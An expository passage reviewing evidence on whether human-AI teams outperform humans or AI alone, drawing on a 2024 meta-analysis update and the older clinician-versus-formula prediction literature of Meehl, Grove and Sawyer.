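Generative AI therefore hasn't removed the average shortfall. There is also no clear evidence that the shortfall has grown, because the change from −0.23 to −0.35 is only about one standard error. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out eight outlying experiments, the shortfall fell to 0.20.

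Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, about 9%, included an AI-only score. The remaining studies can show whether AI helps people, but without that score they can't show whether adding people improves on the AI alone. The two averages also come from different sets of experiments, so we can't subtract one from the other to calculate how much better the AI performed.

Some of the earlier moderator effects replicated poorly in the new data. People with AI scored much higher than people alone when the AI was the stronger of the two, but not when people were. When people are stronger, they are also the better single source, so this result weakens the earlier finding of synergy in those cases. Explanations, which had made no significant difference before, were now associated with larger gains over people alone. Dividing the work into subtasks was associated with better results against both baselines,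 consistent with the tentative result from the three earlier experiments.

These patterns are hypotheses that still need testing, because Vaccaro and colleagues tested each moderator separately and didn't correct for the number of tests. The new results are also about as inconsistent as the old ones, with an I² of 93.8% for the comparison with the better source. The review pools speed, accuracy and creative quality, but an improvement of half a standard deviation in one may be worth much more to an organisation than the same improvement in another.

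The automation could also introduce errors. A separate AI agent, built on a model from a different company, rechecked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions made after reading the full text. It found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in the 30 papers whose data it checked, but because the sample was so small, up to about 10% of papers could still contain such errors.

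### Clinicians against formulas

Psychologists have long asked whether a clinician or a formula makes better predictions from information about a person. In 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 factors, such as previous offences, were favourable for each of 3,000 parolees. According to Grove and Meehl, three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting success on parole but much worse at predicting failure. The psychiatrists also left many cases undecided, while the count produced a prediction for every parolee.

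In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons of clinicians' predictions with those of a statistical formula in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. The formula did at least as well as the clinicians in every one, once a later correction changed a study Meehl had scored for the clinicians to a tie. Grove and Meehl's 1996 article covers 136 studies, on topics from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. The formula was clearly better in 64, about equal to human judgment in another 64, and clearly worse in eight.

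Grove and Meehl left out studies in which the clinicians and the formula judged different people, and comparisons in which only the clinicians could skip difficult cases. They accepted studies in which one side had extra information, as long as it also had everything the other side had. In most of the studies the clinicians had more information than the formula, and the formula never had more. Any bias from unequal information therefore favoured the clinicians and can't explain why they so rarely beat the formula.

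They also adjusted for the level of accuracy. If the clinicians scored 50%, a formula had to score 60% to count as a clear win, but if they scored 90%, it needed only about 95%, because the transformation used stretches the scale near 100%. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) reported the full meta-analysis. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

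These results were fairly consistent across domains, unlike those for human-AI combinations. The eight studies that favoured clinicians had no obvious feature in common, and the clinicians' experience made little difference. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) argues that the way researchers set up such comparisons almost guarantees the result, because the questions have few possible outcomes, the data are machine-readable, and the score is an average over many cases.

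This favours a formula. Suppose 70% of parolees with a certain record succeed, and nobody knows anything else about them. Predicting success for all of them is right 70% of the time, and no other method can do better on average. If a parole board followed its intuition and predicted failure for a random fifth of them, it would be right only 62% of the time (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30%).

A clinician with useful extra information can beat the formula, so the argument doesn't fully explain why clinicians with more information did so poorly. They may have combined the facts badly, or the extra facts may not have helped much. But the argument does limit the result, which doesn't show that a formula would beat people at tasks without a short list of possible answers, such as designing a treatment plan or writing a program.

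Most of these studies compared people alone with a formula alone. Grove and Meehl criticized clinicians who said they used both methods, because somebody still has to decide how to turn the facts about a patient into one prediction. Their objection is fair when the claim is vague, but researchers can test a mixture that has clear rules like any other method.

Jack Sawyer's 1966 review separated how people collect information from how they combine it, and included methods that mix a clinician's judgment with a formula. In clinical synthesis, as Sawyer called it, the clinician sees the formula's prediction and may change it. In mechanical synthesis, the clinician's prediction goes into the formula as an input. Mechanical synthesis came out ahead in Sawyer's tally, although few studies had tested either kind. Most of the human-AI systems in the 2024 meta-analysis work like clinical synthesis,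 with a person making the final decision after seeing the AI's output.
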